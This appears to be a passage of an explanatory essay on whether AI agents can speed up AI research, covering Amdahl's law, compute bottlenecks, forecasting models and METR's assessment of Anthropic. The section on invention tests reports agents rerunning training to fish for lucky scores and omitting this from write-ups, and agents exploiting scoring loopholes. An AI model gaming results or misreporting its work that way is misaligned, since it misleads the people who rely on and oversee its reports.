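Part of this disagreement was about how much of the work an agent would speed up. Owen asked what would happen if an agent could implement and run a well-defined experiment by itself. One researcher, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single model component, said it would automate 60% of their time, which would limit the overall speedup to 2.5 times. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days out of sixty, for example, would limit the speedup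 to 1.05 times. The second researcher also thought that writing the code was part of understanding a new idea, so some of the time saved would go into studying the agent's code.

### How research code differs from product code

Many experiments use code that only the researcher and a few colleagues will run, and they may throw it away once they have the result. This code needs less formal review than a shop's payment system, so the slow reviews that hold up product teams should matter less in research, at least for prototypes. Training code that a whole company uses needs more careful review, because a fault in it can ruin a very expensive run.

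AI researchers wait for chips and for training runs. One of Owen's interviewees kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs and had to read the scheduling system's documentation to submit them. Another described "babysitting training runs" as very labour-intensive. Researchers who worked only on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the American government's database of job tasks, lists over sixty tasks in AI research, including watching runs for signs of trouble and keeping large clusters of chips working. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI already automates it, and acknowledge that these ratings are quite subjective.

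Results are also harder to interpret than in ordinary software work. A developer can easily check whether a saved basket is still there after a second login. But when a model trained by a new method scores slightly worse, the method may be bad, the code may contain a fault that produces no error message, or the difference may be due to chance. One of Owen's interviewees asked what to conclude when an agent reports that a method from a paper has failed, since the agent may have made a mistake. Such a mistake can set research back by far more than the time it takes to fix, because the researcher may abandon a good idea.

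### A two-week experiment

An experiment might take fourteen days, with three spent on coding, eight on running it and three on analysis. If coding took no time, the experiment would take eleven days, a speedup of 14/11, or 1.27. Halving the running time instead would help more, saving four days for a speedup of 1.4.

The researcher can code one experiment during the eight days that another is running. By starting a new experiment every week, they can finish twice as many as they would one at a time, though each experiment still takes fourteen days.

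The gain from instant coding depends on which resource is scarce.

| Resource | Coding | Running | Analysis | Ceiling from instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14/11 = 1.27 |
| Researcher's days | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6/3 = 2 |
| Days on the chips | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8/8 = 1 |

With plenty of chips, a researcher who codes instantly could finish up to twice as many experiments, but the chips would have to handle twice as many runs. If the researcher has chips for only one run at a time and already keeps them busy, results arrive every eight days however fast the coding is. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, four experiments take 44 days with instant coding instead of 56, and spare chips don't shorten that time.

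*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that more computing power allows more streams of experiments, but that shortening each stream would take advances such as faster chips. This slightly overstates the limit, because spreading a training run over more chips does shorten it, up to a point. But an experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for that result, however many chips are available.

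AI can also save time during the run. Suppose an agent watches every run and correctly stops half of them after two days because the idea clearly isn't working. The average run then falls from eight days to five, and the average experiment falls to eleven days, which saves as much elapsed time as instant coding would. Unlike instant coding, stopping runs early also frees three eighths of the chips' time.

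Coding can take up most of the time in a small experiment. If coding takes three days, and running the experiment and analyzing the results take half a day each, instant coding would make the whole experiment four times as fast.

### If labour were almost unlimited

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies that think 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the company has 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate.

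Most of the researchers said the main remaining limit was the time experiments take to run. One said their work already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. The interview summary puts the overall pace of progress at 2 to 20 times the present pace, but the individual answers vary even more.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Speedup of experiments if none had bugs | Speedup if all were as small as possible |
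|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 | "massively" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

By Amdahl's law, a pace of 1.5 times would mean that about two thirds of the time goes on things that extra labour can't shorten, and a pace of 20 times would mean that about one twentieth does. But the researchers were both estimating how long people wait for runs and guessing how far better planning could reduce the number and size of the experiments. They differed most on the effect of planning.

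Small experiments are standard practice and are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so faster coding would allow many more. One researcher warned that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it worked for its successors. A company that tested only small models might therefore reject techniques it needs. Fixing bugs would also save less time in large runs, because researchers usually find most of them at a smaller scale first.

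The researchers' estimates are guesses and are not always consistent. Researcher 5 expected progress to be at least three times as fast, but their estimates for the four specific improvements the interviewer asked about multiply to a speedup of about 1.5 at most. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as faster coding and analysis or new ideas. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

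### How companies divide their computing power

The available estimates suggest that experiments use a large part of a company's R&D compute, which would make a shortage of chips for them hard to fix. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the runs that produced released models with the company's total R&D compute spending.

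| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. The shares measure money rather than calculations, and experiments waste more of the computing time they pay for, through failed jobs, debugging and pauses between runs. Engineers can reduce some of that waste, so AI could stretch a fixed supply of chips by preparing jobs better and restarting them sooner.

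The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, come from the documents they published before going public. OpenAI's total is based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up about 8% of it, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

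According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, 1.8 times the 2024 figure. If AI had tripled the number of experiments researchers could prepare over the same period, and the share spent on experiments had stayed the same, some experiments would have had to wait unless the average cost fell by 40%.

Companies rarely publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track three things, including how labs allocate computing power.

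### Disagreement at the CSET workshop

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of an AI company was using AI to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built.

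Nobody disputed that companies were already using AI for such work, but participants disagreed about where it would lead. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, trace much of the disagreement to four different pictures of research:

- AI takes over more and more of the work, and each advance speeds up the next.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but the results are too small to keep the acceleration going.
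- AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people still have to devise new research programmes and operate data centres, so progress stays limited as in Amdahl's law.
- Automation keeps revealing new kinds of work that only people can do, an "expanding pie" in which progress may be very fast but people remain central.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. The possible lasting limits were tasks that AI can't do, computing power, and a shortage of data for applying AI outside AI research. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle this soon, because people can explain the same observation in opposite ways. For instance, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some people could blame a lack of general intelligence, while others could blame a software problem that better tools would fix.

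If the same few tasks slow research down year after year while everything around them gets faster, that is evidence for the picture based on Amdahl's law. If researchers keep moving to tasks that didn't exist before, that is evidence for the expanding pie picture.

### Tests of invention

Owen's interviewees expected inventing new techniques to be one of the tasks that people would keep doing the longest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Owen and Bye asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method of post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Each agent could use 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, but had no internet access. The GPU time would cost $4,500 to $9,000 at the prices that Denain and Wu assume.

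The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed down training. At similar training times, and excluding improvements due to chance, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's gain.

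Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly the same training run until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. People would therefore have to check such work closely.

Newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper also fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Having the idea was evidently not enough, since getting a known method to work also takes many small choices about settings and a sense of which disappointing results to ignore. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments.

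However, SDPO is a single technique, and it worked well enough to publish. Most human ideas don't work that well, and a human team with one attempt and the same computing budget might often fall short of SDPO too. Owen and Bye also expect rapid improvement, since recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises another test, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two whole research projects. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed the engineering without human help, which is roughly what the two optimists in Owen's interviews had expected by 2029. But the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing,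 handled dead ends badly and paid too little attention to their remaining resources.

Some progress may not require invention. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research tasks and judged only three (1.2%) to be novel. The agents mostly improved on their starting point by combining established techniques, as human engineers often do. But 16 solutions exploited loopholes in the scoring, so a high score alone is not a good reason to use scarce chips for a larger run.

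## Models that turn faster engineering into faster AI research

An AI company whose engineers get twice as much done doesn't do research twice as fast, because it still has the same number of chips. Forecasters therefore have to assume how researchers' work and computing power combine. Most of their models predict similar research speeds if AI makes the staff four times as productive, but the predictions differ enormously if AI does a thousand times as much work as the staff do now.

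### From labour uplift to research progress

One of the simplest formulas comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt assumes that

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so a company with twice the labour and twice the computing power does research twice as fast. With four times the labour and the same computing power, it does research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Each further doubling of labour raises the pace by another 46%, without limit. This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1.

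"Research" here means finding better algorithms. AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power, and Greenblatt credits that with about a third of all progress. Extra labour doesn't speed up that third, so four times the labour makes overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the result a good deal.

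| Labour exponent | Pace of research at 4× labour | Overall AI progress at 4× labour | Overall AI progress at 1.55× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.24 |

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey that Anthropic described in the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Greenblatt's own estimate at the time was 1.55. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. Greenblatt's formula uses the factor by which everyone would have to speed up all their work, including meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. Someone who finished last week's coding tasks four times as fast with AI could honestly report a fourfold gain and still give a much lower estimate of that factor.

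Having four times as many employees would also help less than having employees who are four times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence. In the AI Futures Project's model, the effect of the coding workforce grows with the square root of its size, so quadrupling the number of coders is equivalent to doubling their speed.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate. For a 40-fold uplift to only double progress, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, lower than any in the table.

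A separate elasticity, between coding and researchers' other work, affects the labour uplift. Kwa shows two ways in which Anthropic's staff could have produced eight times as much code. If coding and other work are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast, and the labour uplift is 2.75. If they are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers spend nearly all their time coding. By the same formula, coding is only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.1. For a given increase in code, the uplift therefore depends little on this elasticity. It depends much more on whether the extra code is as valuable as the old code, which Anthropic doubts.

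### The multipliers in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assigns a multiplier to each of four milestones. The multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms, with the computing power for training held fixed.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Pace of research | Time to next milestone without AI's help | Forecast time with AI's help |
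|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding for AI research, as well as the best human and 30 times as fast | 5× | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times as fast | 25× | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250× | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000× | – | – |

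For the first two milestones, the company must also be able to run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing power.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. That alone would speed up the two-week experiment with three days of coding by a factor of at most 1.27. They reach a factor of 5 because they expect faster coding to make better use of the chips. The company could give all its chips to its most important project, which today would leave them idle while people code. They guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They guess a further factor of 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, the same from avoiding wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from running more elaborate experiments. Blind spots shared by all copies of one AI would reduce the speedup by up to a fifth. Together these guesses give a factor of 5.8,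 which they lower to 5.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the savings don't overlap, but they probably do. If a company would have stopped a bad run after an hour, shrinking that run saves very little. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that figure as too high, and they acknowledge that it is a reason to distrust the 5 as well.

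Kokotajlo and Lifland instead based their figure of 25 on two calculations that start from surveys. In the first, every researcher works 30 times as fast and so has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research needs more computing power, and arrived at a sevenfold speedup. Greenblatt's formula gives 6.5 for the same case. If they had kept the 60%, the speedup would have been about 14.

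They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. After a deduction for lack of diversity, the result was 26. The second calculation gives 24. It starts from Forethought's five interviews, in which researchers imagined 30 fast copies of each employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement surprising, but the two calculations are not independent because both include the same factor of 2.5.

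### Partial and complete automation

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such multipliers require AI to speed up almost everything. If 1% of the work gets no help, the speedup is limited to 100-fold, which would rule out the last two rows of the table. Even a 25-fold speedup requires AI to help with at least 96% of the work. The post mentions many activities outside the usual cycle of experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety, and predicts that some of them will be hard to automate.

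Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, arguing that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research without speeding up implementation, even if implementation took half of the researchers' time. The post replies that this holds only if progress is the product of two factors, choosing experiments and carrying them out. When research involves many activities, strength in one won't always make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that can't judge whether a model's answers on a subjective task have improved will struggle to improve them, however well it chooses its other experiments.

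Greenblatt replies that the later milestones already rule out tasks that AI doesn't speed up. By definition, a superhuman researcher can do the whole job of the best human 30 times as fast. Suppose AI is no better than people at the hardest 1% of the work, and everything else takes no time. That 1% still goes 30 times as fast, so the overall speedup is limited to 3,000 times rather than 100. The remaining limit is computing power, because thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

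The post's writer accepted that the Amdahl argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The disagreement then moved to how long AI will take to get from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and otherwise expect the step to take four years at a human pace. The writer thinks this is too short if "researcher" covers everything that goes into making a better model.

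The original objection therefore still applies in another form. A high multiplier is easier to defend if the milestone covers every task, but such a milestone is harder to reach. Until it is reached, automation is partial, and Amdahl's law applies in full to any task that AI still does too badly to be useful. If AI agents choose bad experiments, for example, a thousand fast ones may be less useful than one good researcher.

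### How far labour can replace computing power

Sceptics of very fast progress argue that machine learning is an experimental science, so past a certain point more AI researchers would just wait for the same chips, and that ideas would keep getting harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this argument with the same kind of formula as the fixed-staff model, but holds computing power fixed instead. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited labour speeds up research by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

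The last column of the table shows Forethought's ceilings, and the other columns apply the same formula to smaller amounts of labour.

| σ between labour and computing power | 4× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

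With four times the labour, research becomes between 1.6 and 2 times as fast, whatever the elasticity. Current measurements of uplift therefore give little evidence about which row is right. With a thousand times the labour, the speedup ranges from 2 to 32 times, depending on the elasticity.

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI took a figure of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that research could never become more than about six times as fast without more chips. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research:

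- The economic studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while full automation could change it a thousandfold.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the elasticity gets closer to 1. AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks rather than decades.
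- More efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.

A sceptic can respond that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run far fewer of those experiments than it could ten years ago because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is a strong reply. Either such experiments matter less than sceptics think, or the many researchers companies hired over that decade made up for the shortage.

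The formula also assumes that labour and computing power are in balance today. It would give the same ceiling of six to a world with all of today's chips but only one slow-thinking researcher, although adding a few thousand fast researchers would speed up its research by much more than six times. The real ceiling for today's companies is higher than the one in the table if they are short of good researchers, and lower if they are already short of chips.

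Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software alone does as much within a year as 100,000 times the training compute would have done, at 10% to 40%. Forethought says that the choice between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference in the early stages, but with a thousand times the labour, the pace is already 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

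In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got an elasticity of 2.58.

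They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the leading models. These became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so fast. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same data suggest either that labour can easily replace computing power or that it can't replace it at all, depending on the assumption about experiments.

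The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would change little, but if it changed over the decade, both could be wrong. The headcounts include sales and operations staff.

In the same paper's theory, fixed computing power caps research effort when the elasticity is below 1, however many AI researchers there are. Research can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that there would be explosive growth even with a constant human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

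### Slow corporations

Since the data don't settle the question, a thought experiment about "slow corporations" compares three AI companies. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only a fiftieth of the time to use it, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp. They work 50 times as fast, and all are as good as the best in the world.

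Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. The proposer guesses that NormalCorp would make the same progress in at most a tenth of the time. If losing that much labour slows progress at least 10-fold, gaining as much should speed it up by about the same factor, making AutomatedCorp at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. The proposer's best guess is 20 times. Greenblatt's formula gives 8.6 times for the 50-fold increase in speed alone.

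The argument assumes that the effects of gaining and losing labour are somewhat symmetrical. A critic points out that SlowCorp would do badly partly because companies have developed their methods for today's mix of people and chips. If labour had always been that scarce, SlowCorp would have automated more of its routine experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. Its disadvantage would be smaller, and the argument would then imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. But AutomatedCorp could adapt too, by inventing methods that use a lot of thought and few chips. The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that the limit on the pace of research is just above today's pace, but it doesn't show how high that limit is.

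### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A multiplier describes the pace at one moment. Progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

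- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The value of 6.5 means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on the index. The condition then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

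Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI gave no uplift then and gives a fourfold uplift now, each point increased the uplift by about 9% on average. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in this way, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

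Both numbers could easily be wrong. The fourfold uplift is the survey figure that Greenblatt doubts, and it describes only labour, while research effort also includes computing power. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift adds only about 5% per point. The threshold, however, may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that input changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their 9% but above the 5% from Greenblatt's exponent.

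They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose a model's running cost comes equally from two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that algorithm's cost falls to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms instead of researchers' time. AI might produce a burst of progress on problems whose results are easy to check, then depend on people for the rest. Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so their benefits would stall without more chips.

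Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine economists, discuss it in a July note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Better judgement instead of more experiments

If chips are the scarce resource, the value of AI researchers depends on how much they learn from each run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company with limited chips should use them only for the best ideas, so an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's isn't worth running. This goes too far, because an AI with ordinary ideas can still find faults before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. But most of the potential gain probably does have to come from better judgement.

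Researchers think judgement matters a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median. They typically answered that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. The respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and nobody has seen either kind of company.

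The much higher multipliers in *AI 2027* would require judgement far better than the best human's. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of how research could become 2,500 times as fast. AI would choose experiments 10 times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, as the essay notes. Coding skill would directly help only with avoiding bugs, which is the smallest factor, and perhaps with saving computing power.

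### The AI Futures model in August 2026

The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, treats coding and judgement separately. The model first forecasts the Automated Coder, which can take over all of a company's coding. The next stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

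The group used to forecast the first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

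Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes when one input is different.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Remainder doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
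| Remainder doubles every 10 months | early 2030 |
| Uplift was 1.5 in August 2026 | October 2028 |
| Uplift was 1.04, the lowest estimate from METR's second trial | spring 2030 |
| Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the amount above 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys are an unreliable basis for a growth rate because employees may overestimate uplift more as the tools become more impressive.

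Extrapolations from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. Assuming companies go as fast as they technically can, Kokotajlo's median after weighing all three methods was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group again moved its forecasts earlier.

A 20-fold uplift in coding would speed up research by less than a factor of 20. An earlier version of the model set the elasticity between coding labour and computing power for experiments at about 0.87, so extra coding helps less and less as computing power becomes the bottleneck. This limit is like the one in Amdahl's law. The model has no such limit for research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment.

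After the Automated Coder, the pace depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without better coding or more chips. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. The August version gives a lower probability of very fast progress than before, because it includes the fact that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms.

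METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish between coding and research taste. Its model can estimate when AI will do nearly all the work, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. If superhuman taste makes research many times more efficient, that progress could be much faster than the model predicts.

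## Measurements inside AI companies

A growth model needs an estimate of the current pace of AI research to forecast its future pace. Three leading companies gave outsiders some evidence of the current pace in the second half of 2026, but the evidence is mixed. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported that its own models were improving at their usual rate. OpenAI gave no overall figure but described in detail what its researchers delegate to agents.

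### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the data analysis. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

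The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's final judgement of "around twice" as fast applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

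Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The 1.9 estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model was about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise kept their old pace.

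A single jump would matter much less than a lasting change of pace. To separate the two, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks later. So a jump explains some of the apparent acceleration, but most of it remains. These fits use few models and have wide margins of error, and dprkay adds that the whole pattern could be noise.

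Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence may make the case stronger than the public graph does, but readers have to trust METR on that.

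The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold that applies when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

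In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

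### What else could have sped up Anthropic's research

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

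Tadepalli objects more generally that if AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. A sensible company then gives its researchers more chips. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

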